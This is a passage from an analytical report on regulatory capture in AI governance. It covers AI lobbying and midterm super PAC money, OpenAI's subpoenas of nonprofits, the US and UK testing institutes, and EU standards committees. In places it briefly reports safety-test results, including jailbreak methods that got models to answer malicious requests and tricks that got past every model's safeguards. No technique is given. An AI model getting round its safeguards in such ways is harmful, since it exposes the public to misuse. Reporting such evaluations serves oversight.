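Tran and colleagues go too far in calling civil-society commenters honest brokers in Pielke's sense because the commenters draw on many kinds of source. Pielke's honest broker widens the choice of policies, whereas a campaigner can cite 40 varied sources in support of a single policy. The researchers concede that they did not record which policies each comment endorsed.

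### Why the three studies differ

Suppose a developer's head of policy persuades officials over dinner that a new testing programme should concentrate on chemical weapons. The company later submits a three-page comment with two links. Some of Wei's interviewees might hear about the dinner, but Reuters probably would not. Tran's method would record a short comment with little evidence. Each study would be accurate about what it observed, but the influence would have happened before the docket opened.

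The figures for lobbying fit this explanation. Lobbying was among the main channels in 13 of Wei's 17 interviews and appeared in 3% of Birhane's Reuters articles. The interviews and the comments overlap only on information overload, where they agree. One expert mentioned it, giving as an example a set of industry comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The studies also differ in whose influence they examined. Wei and colleagues excluded influence by interests outside industry, and Birhane's list describes corporate behaviour. Tran and colleagues applied the same measure to every group and found problems with all of them. Academic evidence about capture by governments or safety campaigners is scarce partly because few researchers have looked for it.

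None of the three measured whether attempts at influence worked. Research on other American rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues report studies in which well-funded commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also describe Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which examined 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the comment led to no change in the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments to protect themselves in court. A final rule may therefore discuss a company's comment at length even if the comment had little effect.

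### Lobbyists and election money

Registers show the scale of lobbying but not what the lobbyists asked for. OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million in federal lobbying spending in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic disclosed $720,000, up from $280,000. Both companies spent more in 2025. Meta spent $24.4 million in 2024 on lobbying for all its interests. According to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that 77% of the registered meetings senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry.

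The 2026 midterm elections brought in much larger sums through super PACs, American campaign committees that may raise and spend without limit provided they don't coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks dominated. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, give these details:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
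|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic itself, through a related nonprofit |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

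Bores, a New York state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on the race at $21.3 million, while Fortune (2026) reports $27 million, including $19 million from pro-safety groups. Either figure is more than a quarter of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 seats in the whole cycle. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. No AI company had spent heavily to elect Lasher, and he said afterwards that he would not take his cues from either company.

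The networks' win rates may overstate their influence, because much of the money went to candidates who were likely to win anyway. CNBC counted 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face theirs. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest amount spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate election.

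White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. The cryptocurrency industry spent $170 million of the combined $250 million, according to her later post-mortem, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), so her figures are better evidence about campaign money from technology companies in general than about AI money. Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

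Campaign spending may also influence legislators in ways that election results would miss, such as when one quietly drops a bill after watching the Bores race. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White told NPR in June that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on AI. The message is weaker after November, since opponents of the AI industry's candidates can point to the industry's losses.

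Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit tied to the Public First super PACs. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU (2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money in elections. This limits what the gift can buy directly, but money for policy advertisements can free other donations for campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes Public First Action as a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, a type of group that generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly.

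The money is hard to sort into industry on one side and the public interest on the other. White told NPR that the contest mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's gift supports a safety movement that would want the same laws anyway, and it also helps Anthropic, which competes partly on its reputation for safety. The filings can't show which motive was decisive.

### Philanthropic money and government posts

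The AI safety movement's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Some of its more controversial grants have paid for people who work in or near government.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks and paid their salaries. In December Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to shape President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics argued that one funder was steering Washington towards speculative catastrophes and towards licensing rules that would suit the leading laboratories. Open Philanthropy had ties to those laboratories through a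 $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and through Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic.

Horizon replied that it does not push policies and that its fellows answer to the offices that host them. RAND said that advising policymakers was its job and that it protected its research from funders' interests. These replies have some merit, since the grants were public and the White House was free to ignore RAND, but they don't address how fellows are selected. A fellowship that never tells anyone what to think can still attract applicants who share its funder's concerns, just as a company can support academics who already agree with it.

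Companies pay for government posts as well. Wei and colleagues cite another Politico report, also from 2023, that Google and Microsoft were among the funders of fellows who advised Congress on AI. One interviewee thought that technically trained staff made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be capture, or it could be the benefit of having staff who understand the subject. The answer depends on whether the extreme proposals were bad, and knowing who funded the fellows doesn't settle that. The same uncertainty applies to the Horizon fellows.

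### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the small nonprofit Encode, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its move away from nonprofit control, and OpenAI wanted evidence for its defence. Encode had campaigned for SB 53, a California law that makes large AI developers publish their safety practices. In October Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

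Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding Encode. Encode said Musk was not funding it. A litigant is entitled to look for hidden funding by an opponent, and a critic secretly paid by a competitor would deserve less trust, but messages about a state bill have much less to do with who funds Encode. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the company's conduct did not seem great.

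None of the seven groups is an arbiter of AI risk, so the subpoenas did not directly affect any finding, but they could weaken outside scrutiny. In the economic models, an arbiter is less likely to suppress a danger when outsiders are likely to discover it, and small watchdogs are some of those outsiders. The Midas Project, one of the seven, which monitors AI companies, said it had trouble getting insurance afterward. A few legal demands could make such work too expensive for groups with a handful of staff, even if a court eventually narrowed them all.

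### Accusing others of capture

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also said that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal standard, and that SB 53, the California law it had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

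The exemption is a good answer to the specific charge, since a law that spares small firms is a poor way to keep them out. It is a weaker answer to a theory that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, in which a large company wants the law to require what it already does so that its competitors have to bear the same costs. Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework when it endorsed SB 53. Still, a rule that helps the company supporting it can be a good rule. To show capture, Sacks would also have needed to show that the law departed from the public interest and that Anthropic's actions had caused this. He offered no evidence of either.

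Sacks had interests of his own as a venture capitalist, and the administration he served wanted to override state AI laws. An accusation of capture is useful in that position because it turns distrust of large companies against the rules that would restrain them. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with the safety movement, describes industry interests who "cry 'regulatory capture'" to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues had already questioned whether companies made such charges sincerely, citing Adler's *Framing disruption* (2021), which examined how talk of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry.

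The accusation has also been made in the other direction. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025), which Tran and colleagues cite, argues that companies can use technical claims about safety to steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour them. When a developer publishes its own evaluations, officials may come to treat them as the natural form of regulation. An interviewee at an American think tank similarly told Wei and colleagues that company safety policies and the voluntary commitments the White House announced in 2023 "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation".

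Sacks holds that safety arguments produce too much regulation for a company's benefit, and Yew and Judge hold that they produce too little. Both could be right about different actions by the same company. Yew and Judge's theory fits a laboratory that offers its own tests in place of a law. It does not fit Anthropic's $20 million gift well, because the recipient opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Sacks's theory fits the gift better but does not easily explain the revenue threshold in SB 53.

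The better question to ask about either charge is what evidence the accuser would accept against it, because asking who would benefit cannot test it. If an accuser treats Anthropic's support for a law as proof of capture, and would have treated its opposition as proof that it was dodging regulation, the accusation does not depend on anything the company does.

### The distance between money and a finding

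For campaign money to influence an arbiter's finding, the favoured candidate has to win and then persuade colleagues to change the arbiter's mandate, budget or leadership, and the arbiter has to respond by reporting something different. Candidates favoured by the 2026 spending often lost, and the Congress that money was meant to shape does not sit until January 2027. No filing or study yet links a campaign donation to a changed finding about an AI system.

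Paying for staff can influence policy more directly than election spending. A funded fellow may help draft an arbiter's mandate within months of arriving, and $15 million goes much further in salaries and research than in a Senate race. Staff funding could therefore matter more to arbiters than the far larger election budgets, whether it comes from a philanthropist or from Google. The effect of staff funding has not been measured either, but researchers could look for it by comparing how a congressional office's proposals change after a funded fellow joins with how proposals change over the same months at similar offices without fellows. They would need a complete list of placements, including who paid for each one and when it began.

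## Case histories: the US and UK government testing institutes

A government can influence its own testing institute directly, because it picks the director, sets the budget and runs the website, whereas campaign donors have to work through an election and a legislature to change what an arbiter reports. The American and British institutes both date from November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Officials created both without new legislation, and neither can force a developer to hand over a model.

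### Paul Christiano and the safety movement

The earliest fight over the American institute was about the safety movement's influence. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute, were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that much of that good lies in protecting the distant future. Both have many followers among people who worry about AI catastrophe. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety a month later.

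Christiano was clearly qualified. He had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, and the nonprofit he founded afterwards had tested GPT-4 before its release. He also held the views that bothered his critics. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

To show ideological capture, the critics would have needed evidence that the movement got Christiano the job and that the institute's findings then shifted in its favour. The institute's agenda suited the movement. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release, measuring how much the models could help with biology, hacking and AI research. But President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already pointed agencies towards biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, six months before Christiano arrived. If the movement shaped the agenda, it probably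 did so while officials were drafting that order, as RAND's critics had alleged. A shortage of candidates is also enough to explain the appointment. Few people had tested an advanced model by early 2024, and many of them came from the same circle.

Christiano still held the post in mid-2026, under an administration unsympathetic to the safety movement, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article also describes the institute's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the movement, so the article's praise is weaker evidence here than the fact that Christiano stayed.

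### The mandate of June 2025

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that national security had too long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre took its present name, CAISSI, in the autumn of 2026, after the administration adopted "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

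NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include serving as industry's main point of contact in the government, helping companies develop voluntary standards, and testing models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The centre must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That duty is advocacy, so a European regulator has good reason to doubt a clean report from the centre on an American model.

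By the standard that separates capture from politics, the new mandate was a political choice, although it looks like a step towards industry capture, or towards state capture by a government that wants its own companies to win. Americans had elected a new president, and Lutnick rewrote the remit in public, where opponents could object. But the change does make later capture harder to spot, because a finding that favours American companies may now be exactly what the institute is mandated to produce.

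The mandate also tells CAISSI to look for backdoors and foreign influence only in adversaries' systems, though it is to measure the capabilities of both American and adversaries' systems. NIST (2025) reported under this mandate that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, against 8% for American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Nothing suggests that these numbers are wrong, but a test for Chinese propaganda is unlikely to embarrass an American company, and the mandate does not call for an equivalent test for American propaganda.

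### Four days in April 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Burns lasted four days, and accounts of the reason differ. A Commerce official told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that the department had decided to go in another direction, and Mitchell's sources say it picked his replacement, Chris Fall, while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also says the White House stepped in, and attributes the removal partly to the White House's dislike of Anthropic.

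One reasonable objection to Burns was that a director who had recently worked for a company whose models the centre tests would have friends there and perhaps shares. Governments usually handle this by making the official sell the shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. Christiano kept his job despite having worked for OpenAI, though he had left the company years earlier.

The administration was also openly quarrelling with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had labelled the company a supply-chain risk because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Anthropic's critics in the White House were therefore deciding who would judge Anthropic's models. This is better evidence of state capture than the new mandate, because the government acted on an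 individual and gave no public reason. But there is no sign that findings changed. Burns left before producing any, and nobody has shown that Fall's were slanted.

Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and in November the centre still had no permanent director. The government salary and the quick departures of the last two directors could explain the vacancy without any bad intent, but it leaves the centre without anyone whose job is to defend it.

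### The halt to published assessments

In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order creating a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, under the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Gizmodo's summary, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. The centre could continue testing models during the pause.

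The Journal connected the instruction to fears that criminals or terrorists would misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. It also described a turf dispute in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Senator Budd, a Republican, was among those who objected. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), he asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA had to protect secrets, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had used its reports to warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the halt became public, so industry capture is a poor explanation, at least if it means that OpenAI wanted the reports stopped. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to prefer a voluntary testing centre to one run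 by the NSA.

The halt also turned out to be partial. ABC News wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad. Publications listed by NIST since June include draft guidance on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves what a person could do without it. They also include assessments of three models:

- GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July.
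- Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July, jointly with Britain's institute.
- GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai, on 17 September.

The models that the centre publicly assessed between the renaming and the halt were also Chinese: several from DeepSeek in September 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November and DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. The last assessment on NIST's list devoted to an American model was a joint test with Britain in late 2024, before Trump took office. The record had therefore been one-sided for a year before the halt reinforced it.

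Low funding can explain a short list of reports but not why the list contains only one country's models. Secrecy is a more plausible explanation, since criminals might learn from a report on an American model's hacking skills which product to target. But criminals can also learn from the reports on Chinese models which powerful model they can download and run without any company watching. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes CAISI as rating GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can copy. (Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and reached a similar view of the model.) A government could still defend the difference, since nobody can recall an open-weight model and defenders need the warning, whereas an American developer can fix a flaw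 after being told privately.

Confidentiality is another possible innocent explanation. CAISI can test a downloadable model without anyone's permission, whereas American developers supply unreleased models under agreements. But the two joint reports of 2024 covered American models with the developers' agreement, and the centre could have kept asking for it. A wish to show American products in a good light, which would be state capture on behalf of a national industry, fits the whole record at least as well as the innocent explanations do. Decisive evidence would be a finished assessment of an American model that the developer was happy to release but an official blocked, and none has come to light.

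### The change to the scientific integrity policy

On 19 August 2026 the Commerce Department rewrote its scientific integrity policy, which tells its agencies how to protect research from interference. Wang (2026) first reported the change for NPR in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. According to a senator's letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the new version drops commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, and a provision for independent review of methods. A letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026) lists NIST among the agencies whose data the public relies on.

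The change probably had little to do with AI. It came a day after the Census Bureau published a disputed report on noncitizen voting with links to a Trump-allied think tank, and both letters focus on statistics. But the change removed a protection from everyone at NIST, and it fits the views of Lutnick, the official in charge. According to the Banking Committee letter, he called the independence of federal statistical agencies "nonsense" in 2025.

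The old policy was in force in June 2026, when officials told CAISI to stop publishing, and it did not prevent the order. The officials could have argued that withholding results for security reasons is not suppression. The policy's protection had no visible effect in the one case where CAISI needed it, so its removal probably matters less than the halt itself. The wording might have mattered more in a quieter dispute, by giving a scientist a rule to cite when a superior asked for a change to a paragraph.

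### Reporting to the White House

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in the article carried by ABC News, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be softened to benefit the technology industry, which would be industry capture through the state. The president had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" the month before, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

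Others see an advantage in the move, because staff close to the president might get more money and a better hearing. ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year. Transformer puts it at about $15 million in 2026, counting half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. IFP, a Washington think tank that has also received grants from Coefficient Giving, estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan. Even the higher budget figure is less than a fifth of that.

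There is also some evidence for the argument about a hearing. In June 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of them a few days before it went offline, and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but that the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the result. The people who mattered were Trump's chief of staff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and some business leaders. Axios's *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Companies with that kind of access to a cabinet member have no need to capture the testers.

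So the centre's distance from the White House had not made it influential or prevented the loss of Burns or the halt. A closer relationship could be an improvement if it came with a published reporting line, a budget and a right to release results. An informal relationship has none of these. If staff are told by phone that a finding is unhelpful, the call leaves no record, and outsiders would see only that no report appeared. The best evidence that the optimists were right would be CAISI publishing a critical assessment of an American model while its staff report to the president's office.

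### Britain's new name

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025, four months before the American institute changed its name. The government said the institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with the narrower focus unless it had been doing very little on bias.

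Researchers who work on present harms lost most from this. They could call it ideological capture by the safety movement, whose preferred risks stayed on the list, but a wish to stay on good terms with Washington seems a simpler explanation. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where the American vice-president had warned Europeans against excessive safety rules. That wish would explain the timing, although ministers did not give it as the reason. An elected government announced the change openly, as Lutnick did, so by the same standard it was a political choice.

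The government has commercial reasons to please developers too. On the day of the renaming, it announced an agreement with Anthropic that covered both security research and the use of the company's models in public services. A similar agreement with OpenAI followed in July 2025 and included possible investment in British data centres. UK AISI belongs to the ministry that signed both agreements, and a ministry that wants a company to invest in Britain has a motive to keep that company's bad test results quiet.

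UK AISI's budget gives it some protection from companies, though not from ministers. ABC News reports that the budget is about eight times the American centre's $10 million, and Transformer reports that it is almost six times $15 million, so both imply between $80 million and $90 million a year. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. These resources let it repeat a developer's tests instead of accepting the results, which is one remedy for information capture.

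UK AISI is also close to the centre of power, which complicates the alarm about CAISI. According to Transformer, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Transformer treats these ties as a source of influence, but they carry the same risk as a reporting line to the White House, because Leung helps to judge the evidence and then advises on policy. The difference is that Leung's two jobs are publicly known, so readers can take them into account when they read the institute's output.

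### Company access and what UK AISI publishes

UK AISI tests unreleased models only when developers agree. At Bletchley the leading companies had accepted that governments would test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything like that access. A month later the institute published its first results, for five models that were already available to the public. The results showed that some models could answer expert chemistry questions and that simple tricks got round all the safeguards. The institute called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow and did not name their developers, so customers could not use the results to choose between companies.

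The institute had said that February that it was not a regulator, took no responsibility for developers' release decisions and would not declare any system "safe". It would publish a selection of its results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive information, and it kept the details of its methods secret so that developers could not game the tests. On this account, secrecy protects the tests and the public, and the institute must accept confidentiality to get access to models before their release.

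It is a reasonable bargain, and it has produced findings that reached the public. Many appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. Companies choose whether to publish these findings and how to describe them. Suppose the institute finds ten flaws, and the developer fixes six and publishes only those. The card makes both look diligent, and outsiders never learn about the other four. Readers cannot tell whether this happens by counting the flaws in system cards.

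Reports on models the institutes can test without such a bargain are a useful comparison. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and GLM-5.2 completed 11. The institutes reported bluntly that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to build attacks. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps as a group, but the written findings do not name the models or their makers. The testers got that figure using versions with the safeguards switched off, which outsiders normally cannot do without the developer's help.

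The contrast proves little by itself, since evaluators ordinarily average the models they use for comparison and the report was about Kimi K3. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) does name two American models for comparison. Still, the colour codes of 2024, the flaws printed in companies' own documents and the unnamed averages of 2026 together suggest that dependence on access has affected whether readers can connect a bad result to a company, and who tells them about it. There is no public evidence that it has changed a result. This mild form of information capture would leave every measurement accurate but spare developers some of the embarrassment that might make them more careful.

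### Statute, appointments and the duty to publish

No statute sets either institute's remit. In November 2024, Kyle promised a law that would make developers' testing commitments binding and move UK AISI out of the ministry into an arm's-length body. According to Transformer's mid-2026 comparison of the two institutes, UK AISI still lacked direct regulatory powers, and no US federal agency or AI company was legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

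Two proposals in Congress would change some of this. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June 2026, would write the centre's present work into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed for the bill. It would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. A larger draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private verifiers. Some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments instead, because the Commerce Department exists to promote business. Those departments have interests of their own, and the War Department is a large customer of the companies the centre tests.

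A statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre, which is the protection Transformer stresses. It would not have protected Burns unless it also set a fixed term and specified who could dismiss a director and on what grounds. At present the Commerce Department chooses the director without a Senate vote, and the White House can evidently overrule its choice. The vaccine committee had a charter and was legally required to be balanced, but a minister still replaced all its members in a day. Britain's civil service rules require most appointments to be made on merit, which gives UK AISI's junior staff some protection but doesn't stop ministers from closing a team or changing its subject.

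No law requires either institute to publish what it finds. Freedom-of-information laws cover both but exempt commercial secrets and national security information, which make up most of what the institutes hold. A duty to publish would have mattered more in June 2026 than a bigger budget. Congress could require the centre to release a summary of every completed assessment by a set date unless a named official certified in writing that release would cause specific harm. Under such a rule, officials could still have withheld the reports on American models, but one of them would have had to sign a certification for each. Transformer's account of the two bills mentions no such duty.

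## Case histories: standards committees and the EU code of practice

The institutes in Washington and London test models, but no law obliges a company to act on their findings. In Brussels, outsiders have more formal power. A committee of private standards bodies is working out what companies must do to satisfy much of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice that most of the leading American developers have signed. Both groups write rules rather than test models. They decide in advance which risks a company must look for and how carefully, so a captured text would affect every later judgement that relies on it.

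### How a standard gains legal force

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in schools, workplaces, courts and critical infrastructure. Makers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. Legislators left the details open. For instance, they required the risk remaining after safety measures to be "acceptable" but set no threshold.

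Technical standards are supposed to supply the details, in five steps:

1. The European Commission sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards in working groups.
3. The national bodies open each draft to public comment and then vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the text against the Act.
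5. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

After the citation, a company that follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission explains in its request to the standards bodies that authorities then presume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may comply another way, but it has to show this itself. Most makers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so the standard may be the only outside judgement that affects a product before it goes on sale.

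The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public has a right to read them. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the Act, says the standards committee must either settle questions about these rights itself, which it arguably has no authority to do, or seek a consensus that may not exist.

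### Where influence enters

Experts join JTC 21 through national standards bodies, which usually charge a membership fee. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, quotes an anonymous expert who watched people from seven countries voice similar opinions and then realised that "they all have the same line manager".

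Attending is expensive for everyone else, because experts typically pay their own travel and hotel bills. Access can also be slow, and one person from a nonprofit waited nine months for the documents. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. According to the European Commission, their grants average €1.65 million, €1.37 million, €833,000 and €366,000 a year respectively. The total, about €4.2 million, has to cover every kind of product that standards bodies deal with, not only AI.

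The four organisations can speak in meetings but cannot vote. National delegations vote, and companies are well represented in them. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society held two of the 89 seats on the British body's AI committee, while industry held 30 of 52 on the Dutch one. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed, but usually has the time and standing to shape it first.

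Fewer people write the text than vote on it. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 members follow the work and at most five write. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, said drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and set the terms of the discussion.

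### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended. The committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list. The group therefore searched LinkedIn for people who claimed to be members or whom colleagues described as members, and added a few from other websites. It found 143:

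| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory adds the first two rows and concludes that business holds 55% of the seats. It acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. It sees no reason to think its search was more likely to find some kinds of member than others, but consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise committee work on LinkedIn. The Commission counted more than 200 registered experts. If the total was 200, the business share could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the 57 missing people are.

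In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of experts, but said it had no official figures. In February 2026, however, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a March 2025 questionnaire had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

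The consultants could explain much of the difference. If self-employed consultants called themselves independents, they would have been counted as independent rather than as business. Even in Corporate Europe Observatory's own count, business has no majority without the consultants. Whose interests they serve depends on who pays them, which they do not have to disclose.

The count also gives little support to the report's subtitle, *How Big Tech sets its own AI standards*. It included about 15 current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Huawei, Amazon and Google, or one in ten of the people counted. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies. The case for Big Tech's dominance relies on interviews about who does the drafting and who turns up prepared. Those accounts are plausible, and JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large corporations typically have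 more resources than nonprofits. But most of the interviewees were frustrated by the process.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply to the committee the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which require members to declare conflicts of interest and make their names public. The Commission answered that the conflict rules would shut out every company that makes AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. The need for expertise is a good reason to let companies take part, but a weak reason not to name them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model. CEN and CENELEC pointed to a public website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, which they said went beyond their usual practice.

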